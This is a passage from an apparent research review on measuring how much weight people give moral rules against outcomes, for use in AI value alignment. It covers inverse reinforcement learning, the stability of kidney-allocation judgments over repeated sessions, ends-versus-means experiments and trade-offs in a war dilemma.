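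No human took part in this experiment. Another trained agent produced the demonstrations, and the queries were answered by a fixed rule that preferred the trajectory that saved more people and broke ties in favour of more time at the extinguisher. This rule would not trade a life for any amount of time, but MORAL could imitate it with a finite weight because an episode has only 75 steps. The result shows that the method can recover a known, perfectly consistent priority, which is much easier than measuring a person's λ. In a second simulation, the gap between the agent's behaviour and the intended priorities grew sharply when the researchers made 10% of the answers random.

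In that second simulation, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and it broke a vase whenever it stepped on one. One set of demonstrations showed helping and the other showed cleaning, but both avoided the vases, so both learned rewards included this avoidance and it had no weight of its own. When the researchers combined only these two rewards and always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases, the agent still learned to break fewer, because neither reward favoured breaking them. But the delivery reward did not account for vases, and agents with more weight on deliveries broke more of them, trading vases for deliveries at a rate that nobody had chosen.

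### Learning a value system

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the problem into two parts. A "grounding" defines what each value means in a particular setting by scoring how far every trajectory promotes it. The researchers assume that members of a society share these definitions. Each person's "value system" gives every value a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to one. The program learns the grounding from comparisons of how much more one trajectory promotes a value than another, and the weights from behaviour by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

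They tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they knew. In one test, firefighters in a burning high-rise balanced professionalism (following good practice) against "proximity" (saving as many lives as possible, even under dangerous conditions). Every estimate was within 0.002 of the true weight. For a firefighter with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the method estimated 0.201 and 0.800.

In the other test, drivers chose routes through a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai. One driver put no weight on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The method estimated these weights as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The driver cared twice as much about efficiency as about comfort, but the estimates for the two were almost equal. The estimated weights still led to exactly the same routes, because travel time and fuel use tend to rise and fall together on these roads.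 Observing more trips would not have improved the estimates, since the method already had each driver's complete policy. A designer who used the estimates in a city where driving on the fastest roads burned the most fuel could choose routes that the driver would reject.

The firefighters' weights were probably easier to infer partly because the firefighters sometimes took the second-best action, and did so more often when the options were close in value. The drivers always took their best route, so their choices didn't show how much better it was than the alternatives.

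### Rules as consequences

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their model as fundamentally consequentialist. It contains no explicit norms, so breaking a norm matters only through its possible consequences, such as detection and punishment. If a lie has a 10% chance of detection, and detection means a loss of 20 units of good, the expected loss from lying is 2 units. The model cannot explain well why someone would refuse to lie for a gain of 5 units, unless she is assumed to hold some other value that favours honesty. A system built on this account would also lie whenever nobody could find out.

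The mathematics allows a better treatment of rules, because rewards in the model attach to an action in a given state. A designer could therefore add honesty as a value and score every lie as −1, regardless of its consequences. Professionalism in the firefighter simulation already works similarly. If each life counts as 1, λ is the weight on honesty divided by the weight on lives, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give λ = 4. But because the weights must sum to one, an infinite λ requires a weight of 1 on honesty and 0 on lives. In the model, an absolutist about lying would then be indifferent to lives even when no lie was at stake.

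Another approach keeps the rules explicit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a method by Kasenberg and Scheutz that expresses norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter before knocking". The method searches for the relative weights that bring norm-following behaviour as close as possible to the demonstrators' behaviour. These weights would show how people rank one rule against another, but finding λ would also require a term for the good that breaking a rule can do.

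### Evidence from real people

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 recover weights like these from real human behaviour, and no published study appears to have estimated λ for a moral rule this way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had not yet tested their method on real sequences of decisions. A related paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), used people's choices between train trips, but these were stated preferences about time, cost and comfort.

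The closest IRL study measures altruism. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) had 300 US adults play a cooking game in which they could spend time passing onions to a player with a longer walk to the store. In the first round, participants who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and those who identified as White shared 0.14. IRL inferred a higher reward for helping in the Latino group, which matches the behaviour.

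The size of these rewards is harder to interpret. The researchers divided the average reward for sharing an onion by the average reward for cooking with it. This ratio was above zero even for an agent trained on play without any sharing, because holding an onion earned some reward in both cases. The ratio can rank the groups, but it doesn't measure how many points a player would give up to help. Participants also earned no money for their soups, so they lost no money by helping.

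*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), raises doubts about whether such weights are fixed. In 3,456 encounters between 96 participants, one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, and both wanted to cross first. The researchers expressed each player's concern for the other as an angle, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. In smooth encounters, the two angles quickly added up to about 90°, as one player claimed priority and the other yielded. In rougher ones, the total shifted during a single crossing. These shifts may reflect tactics as much as concern for the other player, but either way, an IRL model with one fixed weight per person would average over them. Yang and colleagues argue that demonstrations and reward functions alone cannot fully reveal social norms.

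An experiment that did not use IRL comes closer to measuring how much money people will give up to follow a rule. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) asked online participants to move a circle past a red traffic light on a screen while their payment fell every second. The instructions included a rule to wait for green, but nobody enforced it and breaking it harmed no one. Waiting cost participants about half of their possible earnings, yet 70% waited. When participants first had to answer questions about how the payments worked, only 58% waited. Without those questions, some participants had apparently not noticed that waiting cost them money, and such inattention makes λ look too high.

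*Determinants of Rule‐Breaking in Adolescence* uses the same task with 20 lottery tickets, one of which disappears each second, and a light that turns green after 12 seconds, so participants lose at most 12 tickets by obeying. As with a single survey question, each participant's decision gives only one bound on λ, so researchers would have to vary the delay to find how many tickets people would give up before breaking the rule.

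The price would still reflect more than respect for the rule. In another of Gächter and colleagues' experiments, 29% of participants chose to obey if hardly anyone else did, and 56% if most people did. When breaking the rule also cancelled a $1 donation to charity, raising the chance of losing all earnings for a violation from 10% to 90% increased obedience from 62% to 78%. An IRL program given only behaviour under the 90% threat would count fear of losing the money as respect for the rule, unless the reward vector had a separate component for the expected penalty.

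## Testing whether the answers hold over time

Surveys and records of behaviour measure a person's weight only when the investigator collects the data. If someone's answers imply λ = 5 on Monday and λ = 12 on Thursday, a designer needs a reason to choose one number over the other. In most surveys of moral preferences for AI, participants answer each question only once, so the results can't reveal such changes.

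### How to run a retest

To test whether answers hold over time, an investigator brings the same people back for several sessions and hides a few repeated questions among new ones. Repeating questions both within and between sessions helps show whether time matters. A person who contradicts themselves as often after ten minutes as after ten days is probably wavering, not changing their mind. The investigator also swaps the options between left and right and reorders their features. This makes respondents less likely to recognise a question and answer from memory, and it means that someone who always clicks on the left will look unstable instead of perfectly consistent.

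The simplest measure is response stability, the share of presentations of the same question on which a person gives their more frequent answer. Someone who accepts a violation on eight of ten occasions is 80% stable. The minimum is 50%, but a person who answers by tossing a coin will usually score higher by chance, averaging about 62% over ten presentations and 66% over six. Response stability differs from the share of people who change their answer between two sittings. A person who is 88% stable gives the less frequent answer 12% of the time, so their answers in two sittings will differ about 21% of the time (2 × 0.12 × 0.88).

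Investigators can also fit a separate model to each session and count how often the models make the same prediction. This uses every answer, not only the repeated ones, but the predictions may differ just because each model is fitted to little data. Estimates of λ can differ between sessions for the same reason. In the earlier example with 20 questions, the weights from two sessions would have to differ by about 3.5 lives before the investigator could rule out chance.

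### Two weeks of kidney decisions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two studies that repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants came from Prolific, an online research panel, and completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, six of which were repeated in every session. The researchers analysed responses from the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who had answered at least 300 questions.

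On easy choices, where almost everyone favoured the same patient, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. They changed their answers more often on controversial choices. The abstract reports a rate of around 10–18%, and the averages for the four choices that actually divided participants range from 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six repeated choices, while a few split their answers to a controversial choice almost evenly.

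Careless clicking probably doesn't explain this. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual one (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 for one of the choices). People changed their answers most when a Bradley-Terry model gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for estimating λ, because answers near the indifference point are the most informative about the weight but also the least stable.

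The researchers then fitted models to each session and compared their predictions across all possible pairs of patients. The table shows the average agreement between logistic regression models:

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 85% | 83% |
| Two different people | 80% | 78% |
| Two sessions of a simulated person who follows fixed rules without error | 90% | 89% |

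Participants agreed with themselves only about five percentage points more than with a stranger. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between real and simulated people as evidence that participants changed how they decided. But a real person with fixed weights and an ordinary rate of error would also look less consistent than the simulated one, so a better benchmark would be a simulated person who makes errors as often as the participants did. The comparison with strangers probably makes people look less consistent than they are, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had less sampling error.

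### Retests closer to rules and outcomes

Neither option in a kidney choice breaks a rule, so these retests can't show how much a person's λ changes. *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023) came closer by retesting people on sacrificial dilemmas. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8–20% of participants switched between saying the agent should sacrifice some people to save others and saying the agent should not. If everyone wavered equally, each person would give their less frequent answer about 4–11% of the time. These judgments therefore look at least as steady as the controversial kidney choices, but that may be because the dilemmas were further from most people's indifference points.

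*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) cites test-retest correlations above 0.80 for the CNI model's measures of sensitivity to consequences and to norms, but only 0.41 for its measure of general preference for inaction. If κ, the reluctance to intervene, is similarly changeable, researchers who use only standard dilemmas will mistake changes in κ for changes in λ. The high correlations for the other two parameters don't show that people's sensitivity stayed at the same level, because a correlation would remain perfect if everyone's sensitivity fell by half.

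People's broader moral convictions seem to last. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found in five longitudinal studies, covering 19 topics, that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as moral. But someone's opposition to killing can stay firm while the number of lives that would override it changes.

Moral choices are no less stable than is typical of AI training data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. A person who is 86% stable, as on the controversial kidney choices, would give the same answer twice about 76% of the time.

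### A larger study with four groups of respondents

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the kidney design on a larger scale. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. Each session again had 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The patients now differed in up to eight features, and the researchers varied the difficulty of the choices. In the easiest repeated choices, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each.

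On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were less stable on choices that their own model rated as close, and when they drew on many features. To measure agreement between sessions, the researchers corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models score 0.6 if they agree on 80% of comparisons when chance alone would produce 50%. Model stability tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12), so much of the disagreement between models must come from something other than gradual change over these few days.

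The researchers divided participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups:

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
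| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and changed their relative importance between sessions |

Splitting the sample at the median always labels about half of it unstable, however steady people are, so the group sizes do not show how common serious instability is. People in the last group may not have changed their values, since random answers also make the fitted importance of each feature jump from session to session. The two kinds of stability were strongly correlated (0.65).

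Unstable people were harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's choices together had a gap of only five points, but it made more errors in every group. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the best prediction for a repeated question is the person's usual answer, and someone who is 80% stable gives a different answer one time in five. For the group that was unstable on both measures, networks trained on the first, third or fourth session also became less accurate as they predicted further ahead, while the trend for the second session narrowly missed significance.

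Five sessions took about eight days on average, so the study didn't measure changes over years, which could be much larger. The respondents were laypeople with nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently. Attrition probably makes the answers look more stable than they would in a general survey, since the people who returned for three sessions and passed every check are likely to be unusually careful.

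### What instability does to λ

Under the logit model, some answers will change even if the weight stays the same. For example, the earlier respondent with β(outcome) = 0.4 and a λ of 5 refuses 12% of the time at ten lives. It matters more whether people also give answers unrelated to the numbers.

Suppose that a respondent tosses a coin on 20% of questions and follows the logit model on the rest. The acceptance curve becomes flatter, but it still crosses 50% at five lives, because the random answers are evenly split. If the respondent instead refuses automatically on a share r of questions, perhaps because the word "kill" ends the matter, the chance of accepting becomes:

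P(accept) = (1 − r) / (1 + e^(−z))

Setting this to 50% gives an apparent weight of λ − ln(1 − 2r) / β(outcome). With r = 0.2 and β(outcome) = 0.4, the second term adds about 1.3 lives, so the apparent λ is 6.3. The shift is larger for a less consistent person, such as the earlier respondent with coefficients of 0.1 and −0.5, who also has a true λ of 5:

| 20% of answers are | Apparent λ when β(outcome) = 0.4 | Apparent λ when β(outcome) = 0.1 |
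|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 5 | 5 |
| Automatic refusals | 6.3 | 10.1 |
| Automatic acceptances | 3.7 | About 0 |

Once half of the answers are automatic refusals, the curve never reaches 50% and the person looks like an absolutist.

Even random answers can distort an estimate if the investigator fits an ordinary logit model to a lopsided set of questions. With equal numbers of questions at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 lives, answering 20% of them by coin toss lowers the fitted λ from 5 to about 4.3. The occasional refusals at 20 and 40 lives flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% too early. The investigator can avoid this by spreading the questions evenly around the expected weight or by adding a term for automatic answers to the model.

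Asking easy questions repeatedly shows how large that term should be. At 40 lives, a person with a λ of 5 should accept nearly every time, so any refusals are probably automatic. In the kidney studies, people changed their answers to the easiest choices about 1% to 6% of the time. If all of these changes were automatic refusals, they would raise a λ of 5 to at most 5.3 for the more consistent respondent. Dilemmas about killing may produce more automatic refusals because they have an obvious default answer, which a choice between two patients lacks.

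Real inconsistency can skew ratings in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful requests to an AI system were. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Dropping highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. These differences may be partly an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

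Dropping unstable respondents would distort λ in a similar way. A person who refuses every trade gives perfectly stable answers, while someone whose weight lies within the survey's range will waver on some questions. Filtering for stability keeps the refusers and loses people with moderate weights. In the earlier example, three of ten respondents refused every trade. If four of the other seven failed a stability test, refusers would make up half of the remaining sample, enough to make even the median unreliable. Keeping all respondents and modelling the errors in their answers is safer.

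### Telling a change of mind from noise

Response stability doesn't depend on the order of the answers, but the order can help separate a lasting change from noise. Suppose two people answer the same question in ten sessions. One refuses in the first five and accepts in the last five, while the other alternates. Both are 50% stable. If the order were random, five refusals and five acceptances would form two unbroken blocks less than 1% of the time, so the first person's view has probably changed.

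Keswani and colleagues give two explanations for why some participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, in which case a designer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have gradually worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Their choices would look the same either way, even with the order of the answers known. An investigator faces the same problem if a respondent's λ falls from 12 to 5 over five sessions. Methods that give recent answers more weight suit a person who is learning, and methods that discount noisy answers suit one who is tired, so the investigator has to know which is happening before choosing a method.

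People's answers can change in a pattern even when they haven't deliberately reconsidered their views. In a study co-written by the psychologist Adam Sanborn, people answered the same moral questionnaire repeatedly over short periods. Their answers about harm and fairness tended to move together, which a passing mood might explain but independent errors would not.

A change in someone's answers can also last for weeks without coming from their own reflection. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, then discussed them a week later with a chatbot that argued either from rules or from outcomes. The rule-based chatbot increased people's tendency to reject harm, and the outcome-based one increased their tendency to go by results, as measured by process dissociation. Most of the difference between the groups remained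 two weeks later, when participants answered alone again.

Lyu and colleagues interpret this persistence as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments. Participants may also have remembered some of their answers, since the dilemmas were the same each time. Even if the change was genuine, a retest whose first session came after the conversations would have shown stable answers without revealing that a chatbot had changed them. Whether such a change should count depends on how the chatbot persuaded people, which an investigator can learn about only by asking what happened between sessions.

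### What asking for reasons adds

An investigator can show people their conflicting answers and let them reconsider. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) tested a form of this with 1,313 people, who judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of pairs. On a second look, they reduced 63% of these inconsistencies and removed 46% completely. Seeing both cases on one screen cut the average inconsistency score by 38%, compared with 23% when people saw them separately. Explicitly asking people to check for consistency raised the reduction to 48%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

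In an ordinary retest, these corrections would count as instability, although many were probably improvements. A respondent whose answers imply weights of 5 and 12 could become consistent by adopting either weight, so consistency alone doesn't show which answer was right. The investigator also needs to know why the respondent chose one.

Asking for reasons can change the answers. In three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 people, Ng and colleagues told some participants to think about reasons for their judgments and others to trust their intuitions. Thinking about reasons raised N, the CNI model's measure of sensitivity to norms, from 0.40 to 0.49 in the first experiment, 0.56 to 0.62 in the second and 0.61 to 0.67 in the third. The effect did not depend on how long people took. The share who accepted harm in standard dilemmas did not change significantly, so these results do not show that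 λ would rise. But an investigator who asks for reasons in one session and not in the next has changed the test between sessions.

Participants in the reasons groups knew before they answered that they would have to explain their choices. In earlier experiments by Stanley and others, which Ng and colleagues describe, people evaluated reasons only after deciding, and they rarely changed their decisions. Asking for reasons afterwards is therefore less likely to change the choices, but the reasons may be rationalisations. When Keswani and colleagues asked people who finished all five sessions how much each feature had mattered, those with the most stable answers tended to name more features than their choices reflected.

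The investigator should therefore finish the ordinary retest before mentioning reasons, then show people where their answers conflict and ask them to explain any revision. Reporting λ before and after the revisions shows a designer how much the weight depends on reflection. If someone's λ falls from 12 to 5 because they had misread the number of victims, the investigator can discard the earlier answers. If the person says instead that they now think the rule matters less, both sets of answers were sincere, and another session some months later would show whether the new view lasts.

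## Testing whether a weight carries over to other situations

A person can give the same answer to the same dilemma for months and still apply a different λ in another situation. A survey can't cover every case a system will meet, so a designer needs weights that also predict people's judgments in cases outside the survey. To test this, an investigator can measure the same people's choices in several settings, or vary one feature of a setting at a time, and see whether their answers change.

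### Six conflicts between ends and means

Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, gave the same people six tasks in which the better result required something objectionable. They analysed 548 of the 593 people who completed the experiment, who were mostly students at the University of Bonn. They excluded the fastest 1% and anyone who would rather give €2 to another participant than €15 to children with cancer, because the donation was meant to be the better result in the tasks.

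| Task | What the better result requires | What keeping to the rule costs | Share who kept to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Paying €2 to a participant who demands it | €5 less for the charity | 20% |
| Trolley | Taking treatment money away from one patient who will die without it | Three deaths instead of one | 22% |
| Group donation | Giving up a symbolic vote for a donation that others have already cancelled | €2 for another participant | 32% |
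| Rule-following | Walking a figure through red lights | About €2 of one's own money | 37% |
| Lying | Telling a participant something false that costs them €2 | €15 for the charity | 39% |
| Statement | Anonymously declaring support for destroying the environment | €15 for the charity | 44% |

The trolley task used the same tuberculosis charity as the earlier experiment on image concerns. By default, a donation would save one life, on average, in one Indian state. A skull moved slowly across the screen towards three figures in another state. Pulling a slider redirected the donation and tripled it, saving those three lives instead of the one.

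For some participants, each decision had a 10% chance of taking effect, while the others knew their decisions were hypothetical. The share who did not move the slider was 24% with real stakes and 21% without them, and about 25% refused to act in the classical version with a train. None of these differences was significant. However, the researchers had planned the sample to detect a gap of about ten percentage points between real and hypothetical stakes, so a smaller effect is possible. Real stakes made a large difference when people had to choose between a donation and money for themselves. Hypothetical questions may therefore be adequate for dilemmas where the respondent has nothing to gain.

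Another 122 people faced versions in which the rule and the outcome favoured the same option, such as a truthful message that triggered the donation. Between 88% and 96% chose that option, so confusion doesn't explain the refusals.

Answers to the trolley task predicted very little about answers to the other five tasks. Their correlation with refusing to lie was 0.16, and the other four correlations were between 0.03 and 0.06. About 54% of the people who left the slider alone also refused to lie, compared with 35% of those who pulled it. For the statement about the environment, the corresponding shares were about 50% and 42%. The largest correlation between any two of the six tasks was 0.19, and a few were slightly negative. Just over 10% of people chose the better result every time, compared with the roughly 9% expected if each person's six answers had been completely independent.

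The same participants were much more consistent when they divided money between themselves and others. The amount they gave to charity correlated with eight other measures of generosity, trust and cooperation (between 0.20 and 0.65). A single factor accounted for 23% of the variation in the six ends-versus-means tasks, compared with the 17% expected if the tasks were unrelated. For any six of the nine measures of generosity and cooperation, a single factor accounted for between 39% and 50%. The contrast remained when the researchers reduced those measures to yes-or-no answers. Someone's generosity in one game is therefore a fair guide to their generosity in the next, but there seems to be no comparable trait of respecting rules in general.

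### Different rules and different settings

These results show that we can't measure λ with trolley problems and use it for every other rule, but people may still have a stable weight for each rule. Suppose someone would lie only to raise at least €20 for charity but would pay a bribe to raise €3. In the experiment, this person refuses to lie but pays the bribe, which looks inconsistent if both answers measure a single attitude to rules. A blended objective with a separate λ for each rule fits both choices. Capraro (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"*, makes the related criticism that the apparent instability may depend on which dilemmas the researchers chose.

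The experiment includes one comparison of roughly the same rule in two settings, the train and medical versions of the trolley problem. Participants answered the two versions a week apart, in either order, and the correlation between their answers was 0.50. About 57% of those who refused in the train version also refused in the medical one, compared with 10% of those who accepted. A weight for that rule therefore seems to carry over to some extent. The correlation is also a rough estimate of how noisy a single answer is. If every task was equally noisy, correcting for the noise would double the other correlations, but the trolley task would still predict almost nothing except, perhaps, lying.

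Some of the tasks may not have engaged the intended rule, and a participant who sees no rule at stake reveals nothing about λ by choosing the better result. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the study with a summary by David Reinstein. He doubts that passing €2 to another participant feels like bribing an official, and he compares the lie to bluffing in poker. The medical dilemma has a similar weakness as a measure of the rule against killing, because redirecting a donation withholds help from a patient, which many people regard as less serious than killing.

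Bénabou and colleagues do not appear to have published the study in a journal yet, and Henkel told The Unjournal that they were working on a new version. In November 2024, they registered a follow-up with 480 participants, who could choose a probability for each option instead of picking one. The follow-up's results do not seem to be public. If people randomise more often when ends and means conflict, some of the inconsistency may come from difficulty deciding, as Flanigan and Si's work on indecision would suggest.

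### One dilemma with three descriptions

A stricter test keeps the dilemma the same and changes only one morally relevant fact. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) ran this test with 1,745 American adults in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. In their war dilemma, country A is certain to defeat country B. Millions of soldiers will die if A relies on conventional fighting, but fewer will die if A bombs civilians, because B will surrender sooner. Participants could choose either extreme or, in most scenarios, a compromise that killed some civilians and saved some soldiers.

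Each person judged 21 scenarios under one frame, a description that stays fixed while the numbers vary, and then the same 21 under another. In the baseline frame, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. The second frame changed this so that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers were volunteers. Across the scenarios, the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7.

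About 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once. This is hard to explain with a constant λ, which normally favors killing either all the civilians or none. If a civilian's life counts for 1.5 soldiers, the score is highest when all the civilians are killed if each death saves two soldiers, and when none are killed if each death saves only one. A person who compromises therefore either has a weight that changes as the numbers change or is confused.

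The researchers checked for confusion with a test from economics called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Choosing option x from a set implies that x is at least as good as every other option in the set. It also implies that x is strictly better than any outcome that has fewer survivors than some option in the set and is no better than that option in any other respect. GARP requires that no chain of such choices implies both that x is at least as good as y and that y is strictly better than x.

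Two of the scenarios show how a person can fail:

| Scenario | Options, in millions of survivors | Inconsistent choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 soldiers and 0 civilians; 3 and 1; 0 and 2 | 3 soldiers and 1 civilian |
| B | 6 soldiers and 0 civilians; 4 and 1; 2 and 2; 0 and 3 | 6 soldiers and 0 civilians |

In scenario A, the person saves three million soldiers and one million civilians instead of seven million soldiers. This implies that the compromise is better than saving only six million soldiers, which is worse than saving seven million. In scenario B, the person saves six million soldiers instead of four million soldiers and one million civilians. This implies that saving only six million soldiers is better than the compromise in A, which saves one million fewer soldiers than the option rejected in B. No ranking of outcomes can produce both choices, whatever weights it uses.

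A participant could commit up to 152 violations over 21 scenarios, and random answers produced a median of 61. In the baseline frame, 71% of participants committed none and 94% committed seven or fewer. Among those who chose compromises, 59% committed none. Most people's answers within a frame therefore fit a stable ranking, even when they do not fit a constant λ.

### The exchange rate between soldiers and civilians

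Guzmán and colleagues averaged the participants' answers and fitted a function that gives every outcome a level of "rightness":

v = α^r × c^(1 − r) + (1 − α)^r × s^(1 − r)

Here c is the number of civilians who survive and s is the number of soldiers who survive. The parameter α is the weight on civilians, and a value of 0.5 means that both groups count equally. The exponent r is 1/σ, where σ determines how strongly the answers change with the number of civilians who die for each soldier saved. The estimate of σ was close to 2 in every frame, so r was about a half.

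An exchange rate follows from these numbers. Dividing the function's slope in c by its slope in s gives the number of extra soldiers who would have to survive to make up for one more civilian death:

soldiers per civilian = (α / (1 − α) × s / c)^(1/σ)

When equal numbers of soldiers and civilians survive, s/c is 1 and only α and σ matter. In the baseline frame, the rate is (0.61 / 0.39)^(1/1.99), or about 1.25. The table also gives the rate when one group of survivors is four times as large as the other:

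| Frame | α | Equal numbers survive | Four soldiers survive per civilian | Four civilians survive per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians support the war | 0.49 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| Neither group is willing | 0.61 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

At equal numbers of survivors, the rate more than doubles between the frame with willing civilians and the one with willing soldiers. Within each frame, it also roughly doubles when four soldiers survive per civilian instead of one, so each remaining civilian counts for more when few are left. With six million soldiers and three million civilians at risk in the baseline frame, the best choice under the fitted function is to kill about 1.7 million civilians to save about 3.4 million soldiers. Under a constant weight, the best choice would be to kill all three million civilians if the weight were 1.25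 and none if it were 2.5.

The fitted function describes an average across participants. In the baseline frame, 64% of them individually chose compromises, so the middle average does not come only from mixing people who always choose opposite extremes. But the 14% who always spared every civilian and the 17% who always saved every soldier also affect the estimates, so an individual's exchange rate may vary much more or much less than the table suggests.

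The rate is also only a proxy for a rule's weight. If every life counts equally as an outcome, a rate of 1.25 corresponds to λ = 1.25 for each victim, of which 0.25 is for breaking the rule against killing civilians. But a respondent could give the same answers without following any rule, by valuing a civilian's life more than a soldier's. Conventional fighting also kills people, so neither extreme lets the agent avoid killing. To separate the two explanations, an investigator could ask the same people how to divide a scarce medicine between sick soldiers and sick civilians. If the rate was still 1.25 when nobody had to kill, it would belong in the value assigned to outcomes.

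### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model, in which deliberate reasoning favours saving the most lives and an emotional alarm opposes harming someone. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that the alarm is absolute, so people cannot weigh it against lives saved. People would then switch between the two extreme choices but never choose a compromise. In a blended objective, λ would be infinite whenever the alarm prevailed, and an estimate of 5 would describe only how often that happened.

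Greene replied in 2023 that his theory does not deny that people can make compromise judgments, and pointed to later work in which aversive emotions and assessments of outcomes are integrated. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) argued that he had missed their main point. They accept that his model can respond to the number of lives at stake, but say that no version of it explains why people's compromises are so consistent with one another. Simulated people who responded to the numbers as participants did on average, but chose independently in each scenario, had a median of 45 GARP violations.

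The reply is persuasive about the original form of the model, but the evidence for an unconscious system that finds the best trade-off is weaker. Guzmán and colleagues argue that deliberate reasoning could not keep so many compromises consistent, because a person would have to remember up to 435 comparisons. Yet someone who always saves half of each group doesn't need to remember any. Apart from rounding, this person never violates GARP, because the halfway point always maximises the number of soldiers saved multiplied by the number of civilians spared. The habit can't explain all of the data, since participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But a person who always saves half has no exchange rate apart from the one the investigator offers, so the implied rate is two soldiers per civilian in one scenario and 3.5 in another, even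 though the answers look perfectly rational.

### Accepting a case and rejecting the rule

A designer who sets λ in advance makes a general rule, because the system will apply the same weight every time. People may reject such a rule even when they accept the decisions it leads to. *Should you save the more useful?* (Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen, 2021) reports this pattern in eight experiments with 2,310 people.

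In one experiment's dilemma, an overcrowded lifeboat will sink and drown everyone unless someone throws one passenger overboard. Participants rated their support for the captain's proposal to do this on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Average support was above neutral (4.55) when he proposed it for a single emergency but below neutral (3.69) when he proposed it as a policy for all such emergencies, as if λ had risen. We can't estimate the size of that rise from this experiment because the number of passengers at risk did not vary.

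The other experiments concerned whether to save people who contribute more to society, such as a surgeon with rare skills over someone who has been unemployed for years. Participants might have opposed the rule because they feared officials would stretch it to other cases, so the researchers wrote a very narrow version. It covered only doctors and unemployed people who needed the same kidney, were equally ill and were otherwise similar, and it applied only if there was no other reason against it. Support was still higher for the single decision (5.10) than for the rule (3.91).

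Participants also expected rules to have worse long-term consequences than single decisions. That could be a good reason for a higher λ, or for a lower outcome value, if a known policy of sacrificing passengers would make people afraid to board. But long-term consequences probably don't fully explain the lower support for rules, because in another experiment support was 4.97 for a single decision, 4.22 for a lasting policy based on the same case, and 4.09 for a policy that would lapse after one day. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may dislike planning tragic trade-offs before they have to, or may distrust a mechanical procedure that ignores individual circumstances. If the second suggestion is right, some people will object to an AI system that applies any formula to such cases, whatever the value of λ.

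The gap mostly disappeared when people saw the decision and the rule on the same page. When shown separately, the decision received an average rating of 5.15 and the rule 4.06. When shown together, they received 4.57 and 4.33, and 75% of participants rated them equally. Support for the single decision fell, while support for the rule did not change significantly. A λ estimated only from isolated cases may therefore be lower than the one respondents would choose for a policy. An investigator can guard against this by showing each respondent the policy their answers imply, with examples of what it would do, and letting them revise either. Reporting both figures also lets a designer see how much the weight depends on how the question is asked.

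### Shifts with and without a moral reason

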